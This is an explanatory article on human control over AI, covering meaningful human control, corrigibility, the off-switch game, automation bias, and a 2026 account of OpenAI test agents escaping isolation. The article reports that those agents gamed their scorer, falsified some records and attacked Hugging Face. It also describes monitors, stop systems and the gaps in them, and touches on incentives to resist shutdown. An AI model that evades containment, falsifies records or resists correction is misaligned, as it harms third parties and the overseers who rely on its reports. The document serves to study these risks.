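# Human control over advanced AI, and the language of gods and creations

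## What does it mean for people to control an AI system?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand what an AI system does, correct it, refuse its results and stop it. In a wider sense, it includes deciding whether and how to build such a system. Much of the thinking on the subject comes from older work on aircraft, industrial automation and weapons. Human control now also matters in hospitals, companies and public offices, because developers have begun to sell AI that acts on its users' behalf. People often describe the most advanced systems in language borrowed from religion and myth, as gods or as creatures that their makers have brought to life. Some scholars think this language makes people overlook choices they still have.

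### Agency, control and oversight

Human agency is people's capacity to make their own choices and to have those choices affect what happens. Practical control over a system is more specific. It is the real ability, and not only the formal right, to understand, correct, refuse or stop what the system does. People can keep the formal right after losing the real ability. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a September 2026 column in The Indian Express, describes how someone who cannot follow a system's reasoning, test its conclusions or step in fast enough may stay legally responsible for the result while controlling very little of it.

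A Canadian case shows the difference between responsibility for an AI system and practical control over it. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused the refund and argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, which made the airline responsible for it. Practical control is a separate question of whether anyone at the airline could have caught the error before Moffatt relied on it.

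Human oversight is an arrangement in which named people watch a system's work and can intervene, for example by interrupting the system, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting its settings. The people given this job may or may not have practical control over the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, so a good deal of law rests on the hope that overseers will have that control.

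An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and other programs and so determines what it can do. An organisation can therefore restrain an agent by taking away a tool, without changing the model. A frontier system is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time.

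Control is easy to confuse with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A well-aligned system may rarely need correcting, but if nobody could correct it, people would be relying on the developers having aligned it correctly. A system can also do exactly what its developer intended while the organisation that uses it has no way to change it.

### Three levels of control

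An imaginary benefits office uses an AI agent, bought from a software company, to process claims for disability support. For each claim, the agent reads the form and the doctors' letters, looks up the claimant's earnings in a tax database, checks this information against the eligibility rules and drafts a decision. After a caseworker clicks "confirm", the agent sends the letter and starts or refuses the payment.

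People can have control over an AI system at three levels. The first is a single decision, where the caseworker can open the file, see why the agent proposed a refusal and reverse it, or the claimant can have a person review it. The second is the system an organisation runs. The office has control at this level if it can change how the agent handles evidence, notice when its refusals rise, and switch it off and still pay people the next day. The third is society's control over whether and how systems are built, through legislators, courts and voters who decide whether software may refuse disability support at all and which tests a supplier must pass before selling it.

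People can control an AI system at one level without controlling it at the next. Suppose caseworkers have plenty of time and reverse any refusal they disagree with, but the software company updates the model overnight and the office's contract gives it no say in updates. The refusal rate for people with mental illness then rises from 30 to 45 per cent. Each caseworker sees a few odd refusals and reverses some of them, but nobody sees the pattern, so the office has lost control of the system even though its caseworkers still control individual decisions.

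The opposite can also happen. Managers check the refusal rates every week and can restore last month's version within an hour, but each caseworker has to confirm 300 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about a minute and a half for each. The office controls its system, but no one has weighed the individual claimant's case. Even when both of these levels work, control can fail at the level of society. If parliament votes to forbid automated refusals after the office has let go the staff who knew how to decide claims by hand, society has the formal right to control the system but no practical control, at least until the office rehires.

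The gap between a single decision and the whole system is especially hard to close for AI agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse, because some harms become visible only once they have accumulated. They propose that whoever deploys the agent do more of the work beforehand, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a person. The deployer would then inspect the records afterwards and revise the instructions. The benefits office, for example, might instruct its agent to pass on every claim that mentions suicide and every refusal that reverses an earlier award. Baum and colleagues would use this approach alongside live intervention, not in place of it, and they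 take seriously the objection that it could give people an illusion of control.

### Meaningful human control

A person can be present and still control nothing, so some standard is needed to separate real control from the appearance of it. The best-known candidate, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force before anyone had worked out what the phrase required. Having a human "in the loop" was clearly not enough, since that person might only press a button when a light goes on.

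In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask when a person has the kind of control over an action that makes her responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza answer that the process in her that led to the action must respond to reasons and must be her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to step outside and help a stranger but still stay indoors, so the first requirement isn't met. Someone who acts after brainwashing responds to reasons, but they are another person's, so the second isn't met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn each requirement into a condition on people and machine together.

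The first condition is tracking, which means the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the people from the outcome. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a reason R held, the system would do an action X, and if R did not hold, it would not. A system can give many correct answers without passing this test. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

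The benefits agent could have the same fault. The relevant reason for paying is that the claimant cannot work. If the agent's model learned from old files in which successful claimants had mostly sent long, typed letters from specialists, it might agree with experienced caseworkers on 95 out of 100 past claims and still be basing its decisions on the letter's length. Testers can check this by changing one thing at a time. The decision should change when they alter the medical facts but keep the letter's length and style, and it should stay the same when they shorten the letter but keep the facts.

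The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for them. Similarly, a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible because she chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to provide someone to blame and also, before anything goes wrong, someone who knows enough to prevent the harm and regards preventing it as her duty.

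The same person has to have both kinds of understanding, and in the benefits office there may well be no such person. The supplier's engineers know that the agent misreads handwritten letters, but they assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The head of the office, who knows that she answers for every refusal, believes that the agent reads handwriting perfectly. The system is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though a caseworker confirms every decision and nobody has been obviously careless. Training the head of the office would help, and so would changing the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and the office could similarly send handwritten files straight to people.

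People therefore don't need to approve each action just before it happens. An office could meet both conditions while letting its agent grant simple claims without a person's approval. Requiring someone to click to approve every action doesn't guarantee that the office meets them.

Those who proposed the standard acknowledge its most important limit, which is that a system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. A minister who has the agent tuned to refuse borderline claims to save money, knowing what will follow, is in control of it. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track. The statute gives one answer, the finance ministry may prefer another, and a sympathetic caseworker a third. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes meaningful human control as still relatively vague and contested among lawyers. The tracking test is therefore of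 practical use to an office only after someone has settled which reasons count, and in a public service that should be the legislature.

Agents also complicate tracking. Baum and colleagues use an existing distinction between reasons close to an action (brake now) and the plans and values behind it (get home safely rather than quickly). A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the first kind and fail to respond to the second. Similarly, a benefits agent might send every request for missing documents on time and in the correct form, until ill people give up on claims that lawmakers meant them to win.

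### What the person in charge needs

The caseworker, or anyone else whose job is to oversee a system, needs to know what the system is doing, and needs the authority to overrule it, time to judge, and a working way to stop it. If any of these is missing, she may be responsible for overseeing the system without being able to control it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar list by starting from moral responsibility. An effective overseer, on this account, has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority and a working way to stop the system both fall under causal power. Time affects knowledge and self-control, because a person who cannot keep her attention on the task is not fully in charge of what she does. Intentions are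 a useful addition, because a caseworker whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have everything else she needs and not use it.

The caseworker doesn't need to know how the model works internally if she knows which documents the agent relied on, where it tends to go wrong and what will happen if she clicks "reverse". But that knowledge is of little use without the authority to act on it. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, and their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Lacking a real choice also seems to change how people see their own part. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result concerns perceptions, so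 it doesn't show how many crashes better-equipped overseers would prevent.

Time is the hardest thing to give a human overseer, because organisations usually buy AI systems for their speed. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that military operators would need a long time to form a complete picture, and that the AI is used because they don't have that time. Hurried overseers are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

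An agent's acknowledgement of an order to stop is weak evidence that it has stopped if it can still use its tools. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing, including when several agents work together. In the benefits office, the system would fail the drill if the caseworker's screen froze but refusal letters kept going out.

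Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think real overseers rarely have all this. They argue that developers tell users to check what agents produce but give them almost no means to do it. Theirs is a position paper, and the wider evidence is more mixed. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

### Why descriptions might matter

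Framing means describing a subject so that some of its features stand out and others go unnoticed. Godlike framing describes AI as having the traits of a god, such as unlimited power or knowledge, or the ability to save or destroy. Creation framing describes AI as a being that someone brings into existence, such as a creature, a child, a successor, or Frankenstein's monster.

Either could affect control by changing what people think to ask for. A manager who believes that the benefits agent is beyond human understanding has little reason to demand the supplier's test results. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about military AI on a larger scale, arguing that talk of near-divine, unstoppable technology hides political choices and makes them look inevitable. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev,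 2026) raises the concern that people who credit a machine with moral agency look less closely at its makers. It also discusses old stories that include ways to control a creation. The Golem of Jewish folklore obeys on conditions and its makers can override it, and Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, has a single point of failure. Both works interpret texts and stories, so experiments and surveys are needed to find out how such language affects actual managers or voters.

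On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. In the usual technical sense, superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* calls a theoretical stage. But the order's text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition for now, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The benefits agent and a far simpler program that only recommends which claims to audit both meet that definition,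 so both count as Super Intelligence.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

When AI mostly answered questions, a person usually had to act on an answer before it could affect the world. Agents take many of those steps without a person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, two months later, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a practical threshold, the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

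The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged his industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express column is sceptical of the extinction forecasts surrounding his appeal, and points out that the people issuing the warnings have a commercial interest in the rules. It argues that the case for protecting human agency doesn't depend on those forecasts, because the nearer danger is that people hand their judgement to systems that nobody can properly examine. It includes the question "Can a human actually stop it?" in its test for regulators.

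In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In an earlier Pew study, about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. On 16 November, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, jointly called for the protection of human agency and for "meaningful human oversight". According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they asked for stronger testing and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

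## Can developers still correct and stop advanced systems?

Oversight works only if people can still correct the system. When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they can usually stop the program and rewrite it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) what happens once a program is capable enough to interfere with the programmer. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down.

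Their definition covers more than obeying an off switch. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it ensures that any new system it builds does the same. An agent that stops on command but has hidden its mistakes from its overseer isn't corrigible. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, similarly describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

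### Why a system might resist correction

Soares and colleagues reason about agents with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Suppose programmers build the benefits agent to close as many claims as possible, then realise that they should have asked for correct decisions, and plan to replace the goal. The replacement is a bad outcome by the agent's current goal, because the agent will close fewer claims afterwards. If the agent can foresee the change and prevent it, it has a reason to do so. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant something else, because it ranks its options by the goal they gave it.

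The argument doesn't need a survival instinct. Being switched off matters to such an agent only because it can't close claims afterwards.

Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking the off switch would mostly give it a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They would rather not build any system that searches for ways around its programmers, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

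Another remedy is to give the agent some value for being shut down, but the amount is hard to get right. In a made-up example, normal work is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can tell a lie that reduces the value of its work to 9 and the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent. If shutdown is worth only 2, the agent averages 6 by being honest and 8.3 by lying, so it lies. If shutdown is worth 30, the agent averages 20 by being honest, but it can get 27.9 by misbehaving in a way that reduces the value of its work to 9 and raises the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent. If work and shutdown are both worth 10, the agent gains nothing by lying or misbehaving.

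That balance makes the agent indifferent to the button, but indifference falls short of corrigibility because the agent has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had yet shown a proposal to meet all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their machine tries to do what is best for a particular person without knowing exactly what that is. If she switches it off, it treats her decision as evidence that it was about to do something bad for her.

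The game has a single round, in which the machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it tells her what it proposes to do, and she either allows the action or switches the machine off. For example, the benefits agent might have worked out a new way to clear a backlog of claims. Based on its information, the method has a 60 per cent chance of helping claimants, which is worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance of wrongly cutting many of them off, which is worth −20.

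| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges perfectly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) | 3.2 |
| Defer to a person who approves everything | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |

Deferring to a good judge helps because she allows the action worth +10 and blocks the one worth −20, making that outcome 0 instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free advice from someone who knows the answer can't make a decision worse on average.

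More generally, let U be the action's value to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The machine's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. This is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person judges perfectly, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In the benefits example, Δ is 6 for the perfect judge and 3.2 for the fallible one.

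An agent loses its incentive to defer if it is too confident. Suppose a design fault leads it to put the chance of success at 95 per cent when the real chance is 60 per cent. It calculates that acting at once is worth 8.5 and that deferring to an overseer who errs a fifth of the time is worth 7.4, so it acts without asking. The real average result of acting is −2, whereas deferring would have averaged 3.2. With these payoffs and this overseer, the agent stops deferring once its confidence passes eight in nine. A completely certain agent expects to learn nothing from an overseer, and it expects to gain by overriding anyone who might make a mistake.

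Asking also has no benefit if the person approves everything. The office still has an off switch, but the result is −2, the same as if the agent had never asked. An agent that knew this about its overseer would do better to switch itself off. If it mistook her for a careful judge, it would defer, expecting 6 but getting −2. Asking can still help when people are quite fallible. In this example, deferring beats switching off as long as the person errs less than three times in seven.

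### Objections to the model

Soares and colleagues had already raised the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that a machine can be unsure what people want and still have the wrong method for finding out. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist if someone tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. This can't happen in the off-switch game, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine is working for the person's real benefit. Engineers would have to make that true of a real system.

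A machine may also defer less as it learns more. Its incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty shrinks, so a machine that had learned nearly everything it could about a person's wishes would gain very little by asking her. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, and later work on the game, such as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), cites it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. In their model, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what is good for her. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

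The model also makes simple assumptions about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The fallible person in their model mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, which isn't true of a tired caseworker. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and errors, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

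Designers can't avoid these difficulties by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine that is more unsure than the evidence warrants does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An agent with a browser and a code terminal can choose from a great many actions.

The game is best read as an argument about incentives, and it doesn't show how today's systems behave. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task, although results vary with the model and the wording of its instructions. The events of 2026 are more informative because they involved real systems and victims.

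### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the company had several chances to step in earlier.

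Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using unauthorised internet access and exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July a further alert led staff to a service that agents had taken over. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Agents were on the internet again a day after the restart.

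The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI's staff began to find the connection only after an alert on 19 July about activity inside their own infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that they learned the truth when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that it had already done so.

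The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, a week after it ended, and 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI ended the running ExploitGym evaluations on 20 July and blocked new ones. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that had driven most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July, after believing for six days that it had stopped everything, the company found and shut down one more version from the same family.

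OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

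About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified. METR saw only small and obvious attempts at this, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer. Falsified records threaten control whoever the target is, because overseers need accurate records to know what a system did.

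The agents' conduct fits only part of the theory. They put a score ahead of limits that people had set, as one would expect from Soares and colleagues' argument. But METR also found agents that risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to describe as self-preservation. It isn't clear that the remedy in the off-switch game, making agents uncertain about what people want, would have helped. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway.

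METR's account has its own limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they found unreliable. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs, so the dates above rest largely on OpenAI's own account. METR also can't explain why so many agent runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, which slowed the attack before Hugging Face cut it off.

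OpenAI stresses that it never intended to release the main model involved. In its later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's settings could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for customers but less relevant to research environments, which ran without those settings.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had similar trouble and in July disclosed three break-ins by its models during safety tests, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the misconfigured tests to April, about three months before. Those dates don't establish who first noticed the break-ins, or how soon.

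Anthropic has since suspended some tests that gave its models internet access and delayed a stage of training to improve security, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers.

### The pauses of August and September

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access to it and wrote new tests. OpenAI published this account the day before it disclosed its part in the July attack.

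The August pause was much larger. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for its results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). No outsider forced the decision, which followed the July attack and OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have critical cyber capabilities.

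It also changed how staff respond to alerts. Under the new rule, as OpenAI describes it, its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June staff had correctly identified what was going on and let it continue. If the rule had been in force and the alert had counted as serious enough, they would have been expected to pause the run, because the alarm wasn't false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models.

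In the next incident, on 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI says its own monitoring caught it this time. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that a "kill switch failed", which, if correct, suggests that OpenAI was better able to detect the problem than to stop it.

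The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October but didn't say so publicly until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on the day of the escape. If so, the time between incident and shutdown fell from more than a week in July to less than a day.

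Before restarting, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet and set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. Afterwards, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

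METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses inside OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

In November OpenAI described a central stopping system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model can't produce output without permission from Control Room, which is denied if someone has stopped the job. The model halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, models can't run until it is restored. OpenAI had introduced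 this arrangement for frontier research and was extending it to other work. The monitoring model that watches a training run can also order a stop without waiting for a person to read an alert. OpenAI says it also keeps checking for models running outside the system, the kind of gap that the leftover version of 29 July exposed.

### A release held back

OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was due for public release in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the scope people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's own testers found the problem before customers had the model, and the company stopped the release. In a document of 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

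OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier version. Exame also relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. The options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced a general stop.

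### How much control the record shows

The incidents are good evidence that control failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as an account of warnings that the company missed or didn't act on, and the dates support this reading. In June OpenAI had the authority and a working means to stop the run. The on-call staff traced the activity correctly but judged that they didn't need to stop it. In early July OpenAI shut down the service that the agents had taken over, but it restarted the evaluations while the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The company could have stopped the agents well before the attack, but it misjudged how serious their behaviour was. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

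The pauses show that developers can still stop their own models, in the sense that a company can cut off the computing they run on and accept the cost. OpenAI did this repeatedly in about three months, while losing money and competing with a faster-growing rival. The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is its apparent same-day response in September, which suggests that monitoring had improved where it was weakest in July.

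But a pause provides little evidence about corrigibility. When a company withdraws computing power, it learns whether its managers are willing to stop, but not whether an agent would tolerate a stop it could prevent. That question becomes more pressing if agents can copy their work or credentials to systems the company doesn't run. Some of the July agents did store material on an outside service, and OpenAI had to arrange its removal.

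Outsiders also have little evidence for judging a pause when a company announces one. Liu quotes commenters who asked what evidence they could see that OpenAI had met its own conditions for restarting, and pointed out that safety would be a convenient explanation for a disappointing training run. METR's July investigation provided some evidence, though it covered a period and questions agreed with OpenAI.

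Holding back a release gives the least protection against attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July, because the company may go on training and using the model internally. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

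## How do people lose control by handing decisions over?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. People can also lose control of a system that stays within all its limits, by handing it so many decisions that they can no longer judge what it does or take the decisions back. They keep the formal right to refuse, but a caseworker may stop reading the files behind the drafts she confirms. A user may ask a chatbot whether to leave her husband and follow its answer, and a society may come to rely on systems that it can't switch off without serious harm.

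People can delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they routinely do this while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. If the head of the benefits office lets the agent sort incoming claims, she still controls the sorting as long as she can notice when it goes wrong and give the job back to her staff. She loses that control once nobody in the office remembers how to sort claims, because she then has no one to give the job back to.

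### Why reviewers stop checking

One cause is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output over other evidence. To measure this, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). They showed the radiologists a suggested rating for each X-ray that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

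The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of X-rays correctly when the system's suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still fell from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent. These figures don't predict how many mistakes a real clinic would make, because a hospital wouldn't knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often.

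Deferring to a machine can be sensible on average. Suppose the benefits agent handles 600 claims a day and gets 5 per cent of its drafts wrong, or 30. A caseworker relying only on her own judgement would get 10 per cent wrong, or 60, so she would make fewer mistakes by approving every draft. But then she would add nothing to the office's decisions, like the person in the off-switch game who never says no. She is useful only if she can find some of the 30 wrong drafts without wrongly changing many of the 570 correct ones, and that takes time.

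Five reviewers each working eight hours have 2,400 minutes in total. With 600 claims a day, that leaves four minutes per claim if nobody takes a break. A file with two doctors' letters and a tax record might take 15 minutes to read properly. At that speed, the five reviewers could read 160 files, and the other 440 decisions would go out without anyone reading the file. The table compares three ways of spending the day, using made-up figures for how many errors a reviewer catches.

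| How the reviewers spend the day | Wrong drafts they look at | Wrong drafts they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 600 files and catch 3 in 10 errors | 30 | 9 |
| Read 160 files at random and catch 8 in 10 errors | 8 | about 6 |
| Read the 160 riskiest files and catch 8 in 10 errors | 20 | 16 |

Choosing the right files makes the biggest difference here, but to do that the office has to know where the agent tends to go wrong. If it picks files by the agent's confidence score, it will miss any handwritten letter the agent misreads with high confidence.

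Software companies have the same problem, because AI tools write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

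The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had about doubled. If the benefits office grew in the same proportions, it would have just under two minutes for each claim instead of four.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes on which human reviewers wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

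He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These measures are crude because they miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain later. They are still the best evidence against assuming that less human review must mean worse results.

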